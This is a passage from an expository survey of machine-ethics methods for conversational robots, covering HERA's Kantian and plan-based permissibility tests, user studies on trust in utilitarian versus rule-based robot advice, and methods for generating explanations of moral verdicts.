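None of the principles so far takes account of who is harmed and who benefits. Lindner and colleagues named this as a limitation of HERA, and Lindner and Bentzen addressed it with the second formulation of Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end.

Their Kantian causal agency models keep the actions, consequences and equations and replace the utilities with a list of who is affected by what. Each entry names an action or consequence, a person, and a plus or minus sign for whether it is good or bad for that person. The model also lists the goals of each action and any background facts, such as whether a light bulb works. The definitions are:

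- **End(p).** Some goal of the action is good for person p, and no goal of the action is bad for p.
- **Means(p), reading 1.** The action, or something it causes, affects p and is also a cause of one of the goals. In symbols, there is a v with a ⇝ v, v ▷ p and v ⇝ g for some goal g, where ▷ means "affects".
- **Means(p), reading 2.** The action, or something it causes, affects p, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal. In symbols, there is a v with a ⇝ v and v ▷ p.
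- **Permissible.** For every person p, if Means(p) is true, then End(p) is true.

The two readings lead to different verdicts in the switch trolley case. The death of the one person does not help to save the five, so under reading 1 the bystander does not use that person as a means and may throw the switch. Under reading 2, the person counts as used as a means because throwing the switch kills them. None of the bystander's goals benefits that person, so throwing the switch is forbidden. Lindner and Bentzen think reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "using" someone, but they leave the choice of reading to the programmer.

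The test can also forbid acts that harm nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone gains, so utilitarianism and double effect both permit the gift. But Alice's happiness is only Bob's way of pleasing Celia, so the Kantian test forbids the gift unless Alice's happiness is also one of his goals. Lindner and Bentzen admit that this is demanding. For example, a taxi passenger would have to include the driver's earnings among the goals of the trip.

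In other cases the Kantian test is more lenient than double effect. A surgeon who amputates Bob's leg to save Bob's life harms him as a means, which HERA's version of double effect forbids. The Kantian test permits the operation because its goal, Bob's survival, is good for Bob.

Lindner and Bentzen do not apply their test to Jonas, but the lie has the same structure as the amputation. The false belief is bad for Mr. Smith and is a means to the goal, his health. That goal is good for him, and no goal is bad for him. He is therefore both a means and an end, so the test permits the lie under both readings. This is a strange result for a principle named after Kant, who was strict about lying. The test does forbid a deception in which Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice without intending to repay her, but only because she gets nothing out of it. The model does not represent consent, so it cannot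 distinguish Mr. Smith from a surgeon's patient who has agreed to the operation.

Kant also thought that people should help others, but the basic test doesn't require this. Bob may watch Alice drown, because he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", under which the agent should choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob should rescue Alice, which is the correct result. Applied to Jonas, however, the principle makes the result stranger. It selects the lie over refraining, because the lie's goal benefits one person and refraining has no goal. A programmer could avoid this by giving honesty a goal of its own, such as Mr. Smith being able to trust his robot, and the two options would then tie.

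Kant's first formulation may suit the lying story better. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns it into a logic that checks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. In Olson's example, Karli promises to repay a friend but doesn't intend to. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and Karli's would no longer get her any money, so it is impermissible. The junkyard story would presumably fail for the same reason. But the logic does not derive the fact that patients would stop believing care robots, so someone has to supply it.

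### Judging a whole plan

A robot usually does several things in a row, and judging each one separately can be misleading, because an act that makes things worse for a moment may be necessary for a much better result later. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) therefore adapted HERA's principles to automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of acts that leads from a starting state to a goal.

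A planning task consists of facts that can change, acts with their preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. Some changes happen by themselves at fixed times, such as a trolley moving forward. As before, the programmer gives acts and facts utilities. The principles become:

- **Deontology.** Every act in the plan is good or neutral: u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for each act aᵢ.
- **Utilitarianism.** No reachable state is better than the one in which the plan ends: u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′, where sₙ is the final state.
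- **Do no harm.** If something bad is true at the end, it would still be true after removing any selection of acts from the plan.
- **The Asimovian principle.** If something bad is true at the end, no other plan could have avoided it. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to let harm happen as well as to cause it.
- **Do no instrumental harm.** Nothing bad that is true at the end was a means to the goal.
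- **Double effect.** The plan passes the deontological test and the test for instrumental harm, some part of the goal is good, no part of it is bad, and the final state has a utility above zero.

The main contrast is that deontology applies to each act and utilitarianism only to the final state. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man onto the track. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a utility of −1. Deontology therefore forbids pushing him, while utilitarianism requires it because five people are alive at the end and only one is dead. Double effect forbids it because pushing is a bad act and because the man's death stops the trolley.

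To find out whether a fact was a means, the program removes it as an effect of one or more acts and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. It has to try combinations of acts because removing the effect from one may not be enough. Suppose a plan involves switching on a lamp and lighting a candle so that someone can see an object in a dark room. The object stays visible if the light from only one of them is removed, so the program must remove the light from both to show that it was necessary. HERA's original but-for test considers one variable at a time and can miss such cases.

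Checking plans this thoroughly takes computing time. The deontological check is quick because the program goes through the acts only once. For do-no-harm, instrumental harm and double effect, the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Lindner and colleagues prove that these checks are co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because the program may have to consider everything the robot could have done instead. This doesn't matter for a conversation about Jonas, who has two options, but it would for a household robot that had to justify a long plan while somebody waited.

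### When no option passes

In conversations with Immanuel, some people refused to choose between the two options they heard. A few said that it made no difference what the robot did, and others proposed something new. Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, wanted Immanuel to be able to give both kinds of answer. Their procedure uses the planning version of HERA:

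1. Check each option in the dilemma against the chosen principle.
2. If an option passes, say that the robot would do it because it is permissible.
3. If none passes, either give a "fatalistic" answer, that the robot may as well do any of them since all are wrong, or give a "creative" one, which changes the model so that a permissible option exists.

The programmer can change a model by delaying an event, for example by slowing the trolley so that there is time for a rescue, or by adding facts or acts. They can also change a utility and have the robot explain that some consequence is not so bad after all. This last method looks dangerous, because a robot that may treat a harm as less bad whenever its principle forbids every option can make anything permissible.

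For Jonas, Lindner and colleagues add an act: the robot reminds Mr. Smith how great life is with his grandchildren.

| | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | motivated, healthy | motivated, healthy |
| Acts | lie | lie, **remind** |
| Effects | lie makes him motivated | lie makes him motivated; **remind makes him motivated** |
| Event at time 1 | if he is motivated, he becomes healthy | the same |
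| Start | not motivated, not healthy | the same |
| Goal | healthy | healthy |
| Utilities | lie −1; healthy +3; not healthy −3 | the same, and **remind 0** |
| Plan | lie | **remind** |

The new plan passes every test because reminding him is a neutral act, the final state is as good as any the robot can reach, and nothing bad is true at the end. Most people who heard Immanuel's answers to the lying story preferred this one.

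But the reminder works only because the programmer wrote the model so that it motivates Mr. Smith as reliably as the lie does. In the story he is very hard to motivate, and a listener could reasonably ask whether Jonas has already mentioned the grandchildren. The creative answer is a good suggestion to try before lying, but it leaves open what Jonas should do if the reminder fails.

The lying story is also an odd example of the procedure, because the creative step should begin only when no option passes. Lindner and colleagues test their three dilemmas against deontology, utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle. In the lying story, deontology permits honesty and the other two permit the lie, so some option always passes and the robot would never reach the creative step. Only the Asimovian principle in the coal mine dilemma rules out every option, because whichever way the train goes, somebody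 dies whom the other choice would have saved.

Double effect, as the 2019 planning version defines it, would supply the missing trigger for the creative step. It forbids the lie because lying is a bad act. It also forbids honesty, because that option lacks the goal of making Mr. Smith healthy and ends in a state with negative utility. It permits the reminder. However, this result depends on applying double effect to doing nothing. If the programmer follows the earlier article in calling honesty permissible, the robot recommends honesty and never mentions the grandchildren. Alternatively, the robot could start the creative step whenever there is no single option that all the principles permit. The lying story meets that condition under the three principles that Lindner and colleagues used.

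Lindner and colleagues state that a person still has to write both the original model and the changed one, and they describe generating the changes automatically as an open challenge. So a programmer thought of mentioning the grandchildren, decided that this would work, and rated the act as neutral. The software then confirmed that the new plan was permissible.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method that automates some of this by rewriting a planning task so that any plan the planner finds satisfies a chosen principle. For deontology, the program deletes every bad act from the task before the search begins. For do-no-harm, it marks each bad fact that an act produces and rules out plans that end with such a fact still true. For utilitarianism, it searches for the best final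 state the robot can reach.

A planner restricted to deontology would rule out *lie* and find *remind* on its own if its list of acts contained both. It would find no way to make Mr. Smith healthy if the list contained only *lie*.

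## Deciding which ethical view the robot should speak for

HERA's principles give conflicting verdicts on the lie to Mr. Smith. Immanuel still has to say something to the person sitting opposite, and nothing in the library determines which principle it should speak for. The designer has to decide, and has four main options:

- Voice one view. The robot always argues from the same framework, for example as a utilitarian.
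- Voice several views. It explains what two or more frameworks imply and leaves the decision to the person.
- Match the user. It finds out how the person thinks about the question and argues the same way.
- Look for a way out. It proposes something that the original story did not offer, such as reminding Mr. Smith of his grandchildren.

Most of the evidence is about which answers people like, trust or blame. This can't settle which answer is right. But a robot that people distrust will not be much use to them, however good its reasons are.

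### Do people want robots to be utilitarian?

The best-known argument for a utilitarian robot comes from *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, in which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared moral judgments about robots and humans. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants read a trolley-type story in which either a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought a human was allowed to make the sacrifice too, but still blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

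In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) added pictures of a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a human. According to Wächter and Lindner's summary, people blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the train on its course, but blamed the humanoid robot and the human more for diverting it. The demand for utilitarian robots may therefore apply mainly to robots that look like machines, and less to Immanuel, which has a face and a moving jaw.

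When Immanuel told the coal mine story in Wächter and Lindner's study, the median blame was 30 out of 100 for diverting the train and 50 for not diverting it, so the ratings leaned the opposite way from those for Malle's humanoid robot. The difference between the two decisions was not significant, but only about 15 people judged each one and their ratings varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

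Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki study with a different result. Participants read about a trolley-like decision made by a human, a traditional-looking robot or one of two humanoid robots. They judged the decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when the human or the traditional robot did. Malle's participants, by contrast, treated a humanoid robot much like a human. Appearance mattered in both studies, so a designer can't assume that an argument that suits a robot that looks like a box on wheels will also suit one that looks like a talking head.

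The demand for utilitarian robots also depends on the story. In a trolley problem, the utilitarian option is to divert the train and the deontological option is to do nothing, so people who want the robot to divert the train may simply want it to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue story in which doing nothing is not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who were to blame for it. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, people favoured rescuing the two.

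People therefore seem to want a robot to count lives when nothing else distinguishes the victims, but also to consider who was at fault. A robot using a causal agency model that gives every survivor a utility of +1 would always rescue the two. The programmer could give the innocent person a higher utility, but would then have to decide how many guilty people one innocent person is worth.

### People expect utilitarian advice but trust it less

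"Expect" can mean "demand" or "predict". Malle's participants blamed robots that did not make the sacrifice, so they demanded it. In newer research on AI advisers, people predict that the AI will be utilitarian but don't seem to want it to be.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, each of 1,008 people in the UK saw either human or AI advisers, some giving utilitarian advice and others giving non-utilitarian advice. In some of the dilemmas, harming one person was the means of saving others. In the rest, the harm was a side effect, which people accept more readily. Using both types helped Myers and Everett separate distrust of utilitarian advisers from ordinary disagreement with their advice.

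Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they were especially wary of advisers who gave utilitarian arguments, whether human or AI. Medical Economics reports that the preference for advisers who kept to moral rules was especially clear in cases of direct harm. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* says participants also thought an AI more likely to make utilitarian decisions. A utilitarian robot would therefore confirm that suspicion.

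Myers and Everett discuss earlier studies of human decision-makers, including one in 22 countries, in which people who refused to sacrifice someone seemed more trustworthy than utilitarians, who were willing to. One explanation is that utilitarians are harder to predict. A friend who keeps promises is easier to rely on than one who keeps them only when the total benefit is large enough. In one study, the difference in trust disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable. In another, people distrusted a utilitarian less if they were told that the utilitarian had found the decision very difficult.

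Myers and Everett also describe an experiment in which people trusted someone who respected others' wishes, even if this meant breaking a moral norm, more than someone who always followed the rules, even when this caused harm. The strictest deontologist is therefore not necessarily the most trusted. For the lying story, this suggests that a robot arguing for honesty should do more than cite a rule against lying. It could say that Mr. Smith would probably want to know what will really happen to Jonas.

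*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* seems to support utilitarian advice. Participants judged both human and robot advisers more positively when they favoured the common good over one individual's life, so the robot did not need different norms from a human's, at least in this dilemma. This does not necessarily contradict Myers and Everett's finding. Someone can approve of advice to save the larger group and still hesitate to rely on the adviser next time, when they might be the individual sacrificed.

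### Adding up the blame

Few household robots will ever have to divert a train. Wächter and Lindner therefore asked how much blame a robot would attract if it followed the same ethical theory in all four of Immanuel's stories. They took the median blame for each decision and added up the medians:

| Story | Utilitarian robot | Deontological robot | Value-based robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | lie: 35 | don't lie: 10 | either: 10 or 35 |
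| Forbidden film | allow: 80 | refuse: 0 | refuse: 0 |
| Shopping change | donate: 70 | return: 0 | return: 0 |
| Coal mine | divert: 30 | don't divert: 50 | divert: 30 |
| Total blame | 215 | 60 | 40 or 65 |
| Answers that agreed with the robot, out of 120 | 45 | 75 | 93 or 95 |

They conclude that rules or values would suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation, though they warn that the result needs care. The table supports a much weaker conclusion.

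The film and shopping stories account for 150 of the utilitarian robot's 215 blame points, and in both a utilitarian could easily have chosen differently. A utilitarian robot that was indifferent about the change could return it, which would lower its total to 145. Wächter and Lindner have the robot allow the film because the child would enjoy it, but a utilitarian could also count the parent's loss of trust in the babysitter. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge in their later study that the utilitarian verdict on the film assumes no bad long-term consequences. If the robot also refused the film, its total would be 65, close to the deontological robot's 60, and 95 answers would agree with it.

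The deontological total depends just as much on which duties the programmer chooses. Wächter and Lindner mention another code, which requires a robot to care for people's health, respect parents, be honest and help the majority. A robot following this code would divert the train. Its total would be 65 if caring for health outweighed honesty in the lying story, and 40 if honesty came first.

The value-based robot has the best total because of how Wächter and Lindner constructed it. They used Schwartz's theory of basic values, which describes ten values that are supposed to exist in every culture, and assigned one to each option. For example, obeying the parent expresses conformity, and giving the child pleasure expresses benevolence. They then ranked the values by looking at the blame ratings:

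1. People blamed the robot significantly more for allowing the film than for refusing it, so conformity ranks above benevolence.
2. They blamed it significantly more for donating the money than for returning it, so tradition, which includes not taking what you don't deserve, ranks above universalism, the value of doing good to others in general.
3. The difference in the lying story was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so tradition, which forbids the lie, ranks equal to benevolence, which favours it.
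4. Both options in the coal mine story express universalism, so the ranking cannot decide between them.

Wächter and Lindner then tested the ranking on the same answers. In the film and shopping stories, the robot was bound to choose the option that people blamed less, because that was how they had ranked the values. In the other two stories, they broke the tie by choosing either the less blamed option, which gave a total of 40, or the more popular one, which gave 65.

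No robot could score below 40, since that is the sum of the lower rating in each story. A robot with no values would also score 40 if its programmer looked up the ratings and told it to pick the lower one each time. To test the ranking properly, the researchers would have to settle on it first and then see whether it predicted blame in new stories. They recognise that with more stories, a consistent ranking of the values might not be possible.

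Adding up medians is also unreliable. People who heard that Jonas lied did not rate a Jonas who told the truth, so the totals combine ratings from different groups of about 15 people and may not match the total a typical person would give. The result also depends on which stories the researchers happened to include. The utilitarian robot does better on the coal mine alone, with 30 points against 50, but worse on the coal mine and the lie together, with 65 against 60.

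The ratings for individual stories are more useful than the totals. The differences for the film story (80 versus 0) and the shopping story (70 versus 0) are large and statistically significant. They suggest that people will blame a household robot for breaking a clear agreement or exploiting a cashier's mistake for a modest benefit.

The action most people prefer can also draw more blame. In the lying story, slightly more people wanted Jonas to lie than not, but the median blame was higher for lying. A designer who wanted Immanuel to agree with as many people as possible would have it defend the lie, while one who wanted to avoid blame would have it defend honesty.

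### Immanuel gives four answers

Lindner and colleagues (2019) compared the creative way out with three other answers. They recruited 200 people online and asked each to read about one dilemma: the coal mine, the lie or the film. The participants then watched four short videos of Immanuel, which gave a utilitarian, a deontological, a fatalistic and a creative answer. People chose the answer they preferred:

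| Answer | Coal mine (64 people) | Lying (73 people) | Film (63 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 39 | 57 | 19 |
| Deontological | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| Utilitarian | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Fatalistic | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Most people preferred the creative answer for the mine and the lie. For the film, about half preferred the deontological answer, which was to obey the parent. Lindner and colleagues had predicted this difference, because the earlier participants were divided about the lie and unsure about the mine but nearly unanimous about the film. They suggest that creative answers are particularly appealing when people have no clear preference.

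They also raise the obvious objection that the creative robot avoids the dilemma. In the lying story, its answer makes Mr. Smith healthy without deceiving him. If people believe this will work, they have no reason to prefer either of the other answers, whatever their ethical views. The creative robot's popularity is therefore weak evidence of whether people want a robot to be utilitarian or deontological.

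But avoiding the choice can't be the whole explanation, because the fatalistic robot also refuses to say that either option is better, and only 14 of the 200 participants preferred its answer. People liked a robot that also proposed something better. Even then, most people did not always prefer the creative answer. Of the 63 who heard about the film, 44 preferred another.

Lindner and colleagues defend creative answers by describing a moral dilemma as a tragedy. Their example is Heinz, a man in a well-known psychological test who must either steal medicine or let his sick wife die. In their view, society's failure has burdened Heinz with this dilemma, and a creative answer might be health insurance for everyone. That would be a good way to prevent such dilemmas, but it doesn't help Heinz while his wife is sick and he has no insurance.

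In a fairer test, the robot would admit that its suggestion might fail and say what to do then. Immanuel might propose that Jonas talk about the grandchildren first, and add that if this didn't work, Jonas should still not lie. Researchers could then find out whether people like the suggestion itself or only the promise of a solution with no downside. They could also show each person one answer instead of four, since a user at home would not hear the robot give three less attractive answers as well.

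The robot's job also affected people's choices. Participants picked the robots that best fitted the words "companion" and "advisor". For the lie, the creative robot came first as both, with 42 of 73 participants choosing it as the companion and 36 as the advisor. For the film, 39 of 63 chose the utilitarian robot as the companion, but 28 chose the deontological one as the advisor, more than chose any other. The creative robot was voted the most appealing in the film story, with 27 votes.

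This would make sense if people thought a robot that lets a child watch the film would be fun to live with but give poor advice. However, 48 of the 63 also chose the utilitarian robot as the most "principled", which is hard to explain because that robot ignores the parent's rule. This makes the companion result harder to interpret too.

### Whether the framework changes what people do

People may like an answer without acting on it. *Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether moral advice from a robot makes people more honest, and whether the ethical framework behind the advice matters.

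Participants watched videos of a small humanoid robot called NAO. They then rolled a virtual die on another website and reported the first number they rolled. A five earned 90 cents, lower numbers earned less, and a six earned nothing. The researchers could not see the rolls, so anyone could lie. An honest group would report a five about one time in six, so a much larger share would show that some people had cheated.

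One group received no moral advice. The others heard a sentence based on deontology, on virtue ethics, which is concerned with a person's character, or on Confucian role ethics, which is concerned with the duties that come with a person's role among others. Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people:

| Advice | What the robot told participants about cheating | Reported a five |
|---|---|---|
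| None | nothing further | 18 of 51 (35%) |
| Deontological | it is "morally wrong behavior" | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Virtue | it "will make you a cheater" | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Confucian role | a good member of their online work community would not do it at others' expense | 20 of 47 (43%) |

In every group, too many people reported a five, and no form of advice did significantly better or worse than no advice. Kim and colleagues had expected the virtue sentence to work because an earlier study between humans had found "Don't be a cheater" more effective than "Don't cheat". They see preliminary support for deontology because fewer people reported a five after the deontological sentence than after the other two. But slightly more people reported a five after the deontological sentence than without advice, so the support for a deontological adviser is weak.

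The experiment had no utilitarian sentence, but the robot gave all four groups an argument from consequences by telling them that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. The experiment therefore tested whether another moral sentence helps after people have heard this argument, and cannot show whether deontological advice works better than utilitarian advice.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants about their cultural outlook. People who cared more about status and winning tended to claim larger bonuses. The correlation was 0.17 across all the groups and 0.28 in the group that heard the virtue sentence. A warning about becoming a cheater may have little effect on someone who mainly wants to win. But both correlations are weak, and all the participants came from a US-only online pool, so the study did not compare countries.

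Kim, Wen and colleagues confirmed the main result in a much larger follow-up, *Can Robot Advisers Encourage Honesty?* (2024). In three studies with 1,693 participants, none of the three kinds of advice reduced cheating. Introducing the robot as having moral capacity did not help, and people who saw the robot as more morally capable were more likely to cheat. The researchers suspect psychological reactance, in which people resist advice that seems to restrict their freedom. Another possibility is that people who cheated were more inclined to regard the robot as a judge.

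These results suggest that if a designer changes only the framework behind a single sentence, it will have little effect. A longer conversation may have more effect. Lyu and colleagues found that discussions with a language model shifted people's moral leanings, but they measured judgments, not whether people told the truth when a lie would earn them money.

### Voicing several views

The designer of a robot that voices several ethical views doesn't have to choose a single framework, but still has to decide which ones to include. This decision matters most if the robot counts votes. Under the three principles in the 2019 study, the vote is two to one for the lie. If the programmer adds double effect, the vote is tied. Adding another test for harmful means would then make it three to two against the lie, even though the facts of Mr. Smith's case are the same. So it seems better for the robot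 to explain the disagreement than to announce a majority.

One good reason to leave the decision to the person is that people tend not to want machines to make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this aversion in nine studies covering decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to machines' lack of a complete mind. Immanuel could tell a nurse that the lie would probably help Mr. Smith's heart but would also use his false belief as a means. She would then have both arguments and still make the decision herself.

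The experiments on Immanuel do not show whether people would like a single robot that presents more than one view. Participants in the 2019 study heard several views, but from four competing robots. A single robot that presented two of them might seem fair, or it might seem evasive, like the fatalistic robot. Listing theories is not enough if someone asks for a recommendation. The robot could explain both sides and then say which has the stronger case, but it would then be speaking for one view.

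### Matching the user

A robot can avoid disagreement most easily by matching its user's view. In the film and shopping stories, people blamed the robot less when it did what they wanted. But Myers and Everett found that even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in the future than with a human adviser. So a robot that agrees with its user may not earn much lasting trust.

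Knowing which view to match is also difficult, because a person's answer to one story is a poor predictor of their answer to the next. The person's culture is no more reliable a predictor for now, because language models reflected cultural differences poorly in Ng and Kasneci's study. Even a robot that matched its user perfectly would have nothing to add. If the nurse already wants to lie to Mr. Smith, a utilitarian argument from Immanuel would only make her more confident.

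A designer could instead match the framework to the situation. Arkin and colleagues plan to give a robot utilitarian principles, Kant's theory and the duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and let simulated moral emotions select which of these prevails. Ross's duties can outweigh one another, so a duty to be honest may give way to a more important one. For empathy, the robot computes:

Empathy(i, j) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

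Here βⱼ is how strongly situation j evokes empathy, θᵢ is robot i's threshold, and aⱼ is a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the situation calls for an empathic response. Suppose a child is losing a board game and getting upset. With β = 0.9, θ = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the result is 0.3. If the child is calm and β is only 0.4, the result is 0.05. The higher value could lead the robot to choose a framework that lets it lose on purpose.

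This makes the robot more flexible, but somebody still has to decide which framework a high level of empathy should favour. The designer would choose between ethical theories indirectly, through thresholds and weights that a user would find hard to question.

In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) describe surveys meant to find out which features of a situation should matter. They added a scenario about deceiving a young child who is learning to swim to the game and pill-sorting scenarios that Chen and colleagues used. They varied whether the other player in the game was a child or an adult, and whether the person was calm or frustrated. They also distinguished losing on purpose from letting a child cheat, which they think is probably worse. The surveys were about humans dealing with other humans, and Borenstein and colleagues say that whether the answers apply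 to robots is largely an open question.

Matching the robot's manner to the situation is less risky than matching its opinion to the user's. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that sounded competent, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. A robot could keep the same view but sound warm when discussing a board game and explain its reasons carefully when a life is at risk.

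### Which option suits which setting

If a household robot acts by itself, voicing one ethical view helps the family know what to expect. The blame ratings for the film and the shopping support a robot that keeps agreements and is honest about money. When keeping a rule would be harmful, as with Mr. Smith's heart, the robot should first look for a way to avoid the harm, but it also needs to know what to do if it can't find one. Otherwise, the family would not learn how the robot acts in such a case until it happened.

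A rescue robot has no time to present several theories or ask bystanders about their values, so the case for giving it one largely utilitarian view is strongest here, especially if it looks like a machine. But the rescue experiments suggest that its designers would have to decide beforehand whether fault should affect whom it saves, and they should be ready to explain that decision in public.

In a hospital, the nurse or doctor is responsible for the decision and may have to justify it to a family. Presenting several views suits this setting because the professional can compare the arguments with what they know about the patient. The robot should still be able to recommend something when asked. A suggestion such as talking about the grandchildren is also worth making early, since the nurse will know whether someone has already tried it.

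If the purpose is to help people reflect, matching the user's view is the worst of the four options, because it gives them no reason to reconsider. A robot that voices only one view may push everyone in the same direction. Presenting several views is better, and the robot can begin with whichever one the person has overlooked. It should save its own creative answer for later, because a person who hears an easy solution at the start may never have to decide whether Mr. Smith's health or his trust in Jonas matters more to them.

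## Putting the reasoning into words: templates, argument systems and language models

Once Immanuel's designers have decided which ethical view the robot should voice, they need a way to put that view into words. The robot can use sentences stored by a programmer, a program that traces how one argument defeats another, or a language model that composes new sentences. Any of these can produce a sensible sentence about the lie to Mr. Smith, but the sentence may not state the reason behind the verdict.

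### Filling in a stored sentence

Immanuel answers using templates, which are stored sentence patterns with blanks for the details. When someone asks about the lie under the principle of double effect, the model checker finds that it fails one of the principle's five conditions, the ban on bad means. The software then picks a template that fits the principle and the result, fills in "lie" as the action, and adds a stored movement. Lindner and colleagues include the movements to make the robot seem to be thinking about the question.

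The finished sentence mentions "a bad means" but doesn't identify it. The software could easily be more specific, since the failed test, belief ⇝ healthy, contains both the means and the goal. With two more blanks, Immanuel could say, "Jonas may not lie, because that would use Mr. Smith's false belief as a means of making him healthy."

This works well when exactly one condition fails. If the programmer also lists the false belief among Jonas's intentions, the lie fails two conditions, and someone has to decide which the robot mentions. When an act passes, all five conditions contribute to the verdict, but few listeners would want to hear all five. A utilitarian explanation also has to mention the alternative, because utilitarianism permits the lie only by comparison with honesty, 4 against −5.

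### Extracting the reason from the verdict

Lindner and Möllney wrote a program that works out which facts are worth mentioning. It uses the same logical formula that produced the verdict, so the programmer doesn't have to add any information. The program looks for two kinds of reason:

- **A sufficient reason** is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Logicians call it a prime implicant of the formula.
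- **A necessary reason** is a minimal statement that has to be true for the verdict to hold. If it were false, the verdict would be the opposite. Logicians call it a prime implicate.

Lindner and Möllney demonstrate this on a trolley case, but the lie works in the same way. Take the do-no-harm principle, which forbids causing anything bad, and the model in which the false belief has a utility of −1. The principle forbids the lie if this is true of at least one consequence c:

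Bad(c) ∧ Causes(lie, c)

The program checks Mr. Smith's belief, motivation, exercise and health, and the opposite of each. His health doesn't fit, because the lie causes it but it isn't bad. Only the false belief fits, so the sufficient reason is:

Bad(belief) ∧ Causes(lie, belief)

Each half of this formula is also a necessary reason. The principle would permit the lie if the false belief were not bad. It would also permit the lie if Mr. Smith already believed the junkyard story, because the lie would then not cause his belief. The robot can therefore give a short explanation, "Jonas may not lie, because the lie would cause a false belief", and tell a listener what would have changed its verdict.

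The best explanations usually come from a necessary reason that is part of a sufficient one, an idea that Lindner and Möllney adapt from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In their trolley case, there is one person on each track, and the do-no-harm principle permits a bystander to leave the lever alone. One sufficient reason is that leaving it alone does not cause the first person's death and that the second person's survival is not bad. This is correct, but nobody would bother to mention the second part. Keeping only the necessary part leaves the explanation that the bystander does not cause the first person's death.

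Such a reason doesn't always exist. Suppose the lie also made Mr. Smith lose sleep worrying about Jonas, and the programmer rated this as bad. Either harm alone would be enough to forbid the lie, so neither would be necessary. The robot would need another kind of sentence, perhaps one that mentions both harms.

The program can also be far too slow for a conversation. It explains a do-no-harm verdict on the trolley case very quickly, but takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a double-effect verdict. A correct reason can also be the wrong thing to say. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. "I visit you, because visiting is not bad" would pass every logical test, but the friend would rather hear that the visitor cares.

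### Letting arguments compete

HERA applies one principle at a time, so its explanations don't include the verdicts other principles would give. Argument systems instead start from conflicting views. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an adviser for machines. It represents each stakeholder, such as a user or a manufacturer, by a set of norms. The norms produce arguments, some of which attack others, and the adviser looks for a set of arguments that can be accepted together.

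Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. There are five arguments:

- **Parents:** the house should tell them and leave the police out of it.
- **Law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police.
- **Manufacturer:** the company should protect its customers' privacy, so the house should not call the police unless the law requires it.
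- **Teenager:** smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.
- **Sensors:** the smoking is recreational.

The house can accept an argument only if it rejects every argument that attacks it. Nothing attacks the sensors' argument, so the house accepts it and rejects the teenager's argument, which it attacks. The other three arguments leave a tie, because the house can accept either the legal argument or those of the parents and the manufacturer. To break the tie, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments, with legality first. They have two rules for comparing sets of values. Under the first, the house calls the police, and under the second, the tie remains. If autonomy ranked first instead, the house would tell only the parents under the first rule.

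The ranking therefore decides the case. Liao and colleagues take it as given and describe finding the right one as an open challenge. But the house's explanation can at least include the ranking and the arguments that lost. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which draws on this work, suggests that arguments may make a machine's decision easier to explain because they convey a notion of causality.

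Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, replace the fixed ranking of values with a procedure that ranks people only as a last resort. They apply it to a smart speaker in Norway that has overheard a threat to society. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer. The adviser works through four levels:

1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately.
2. It puts all their arguments together and checks which ones defeat others.
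3. It combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments. The manufacturer's norms establish that the company does business in Norway, and the law requires companies that do so to follow European data protection rules. Together they give the speaker a duty that neither stakeholder's norms produce alone.
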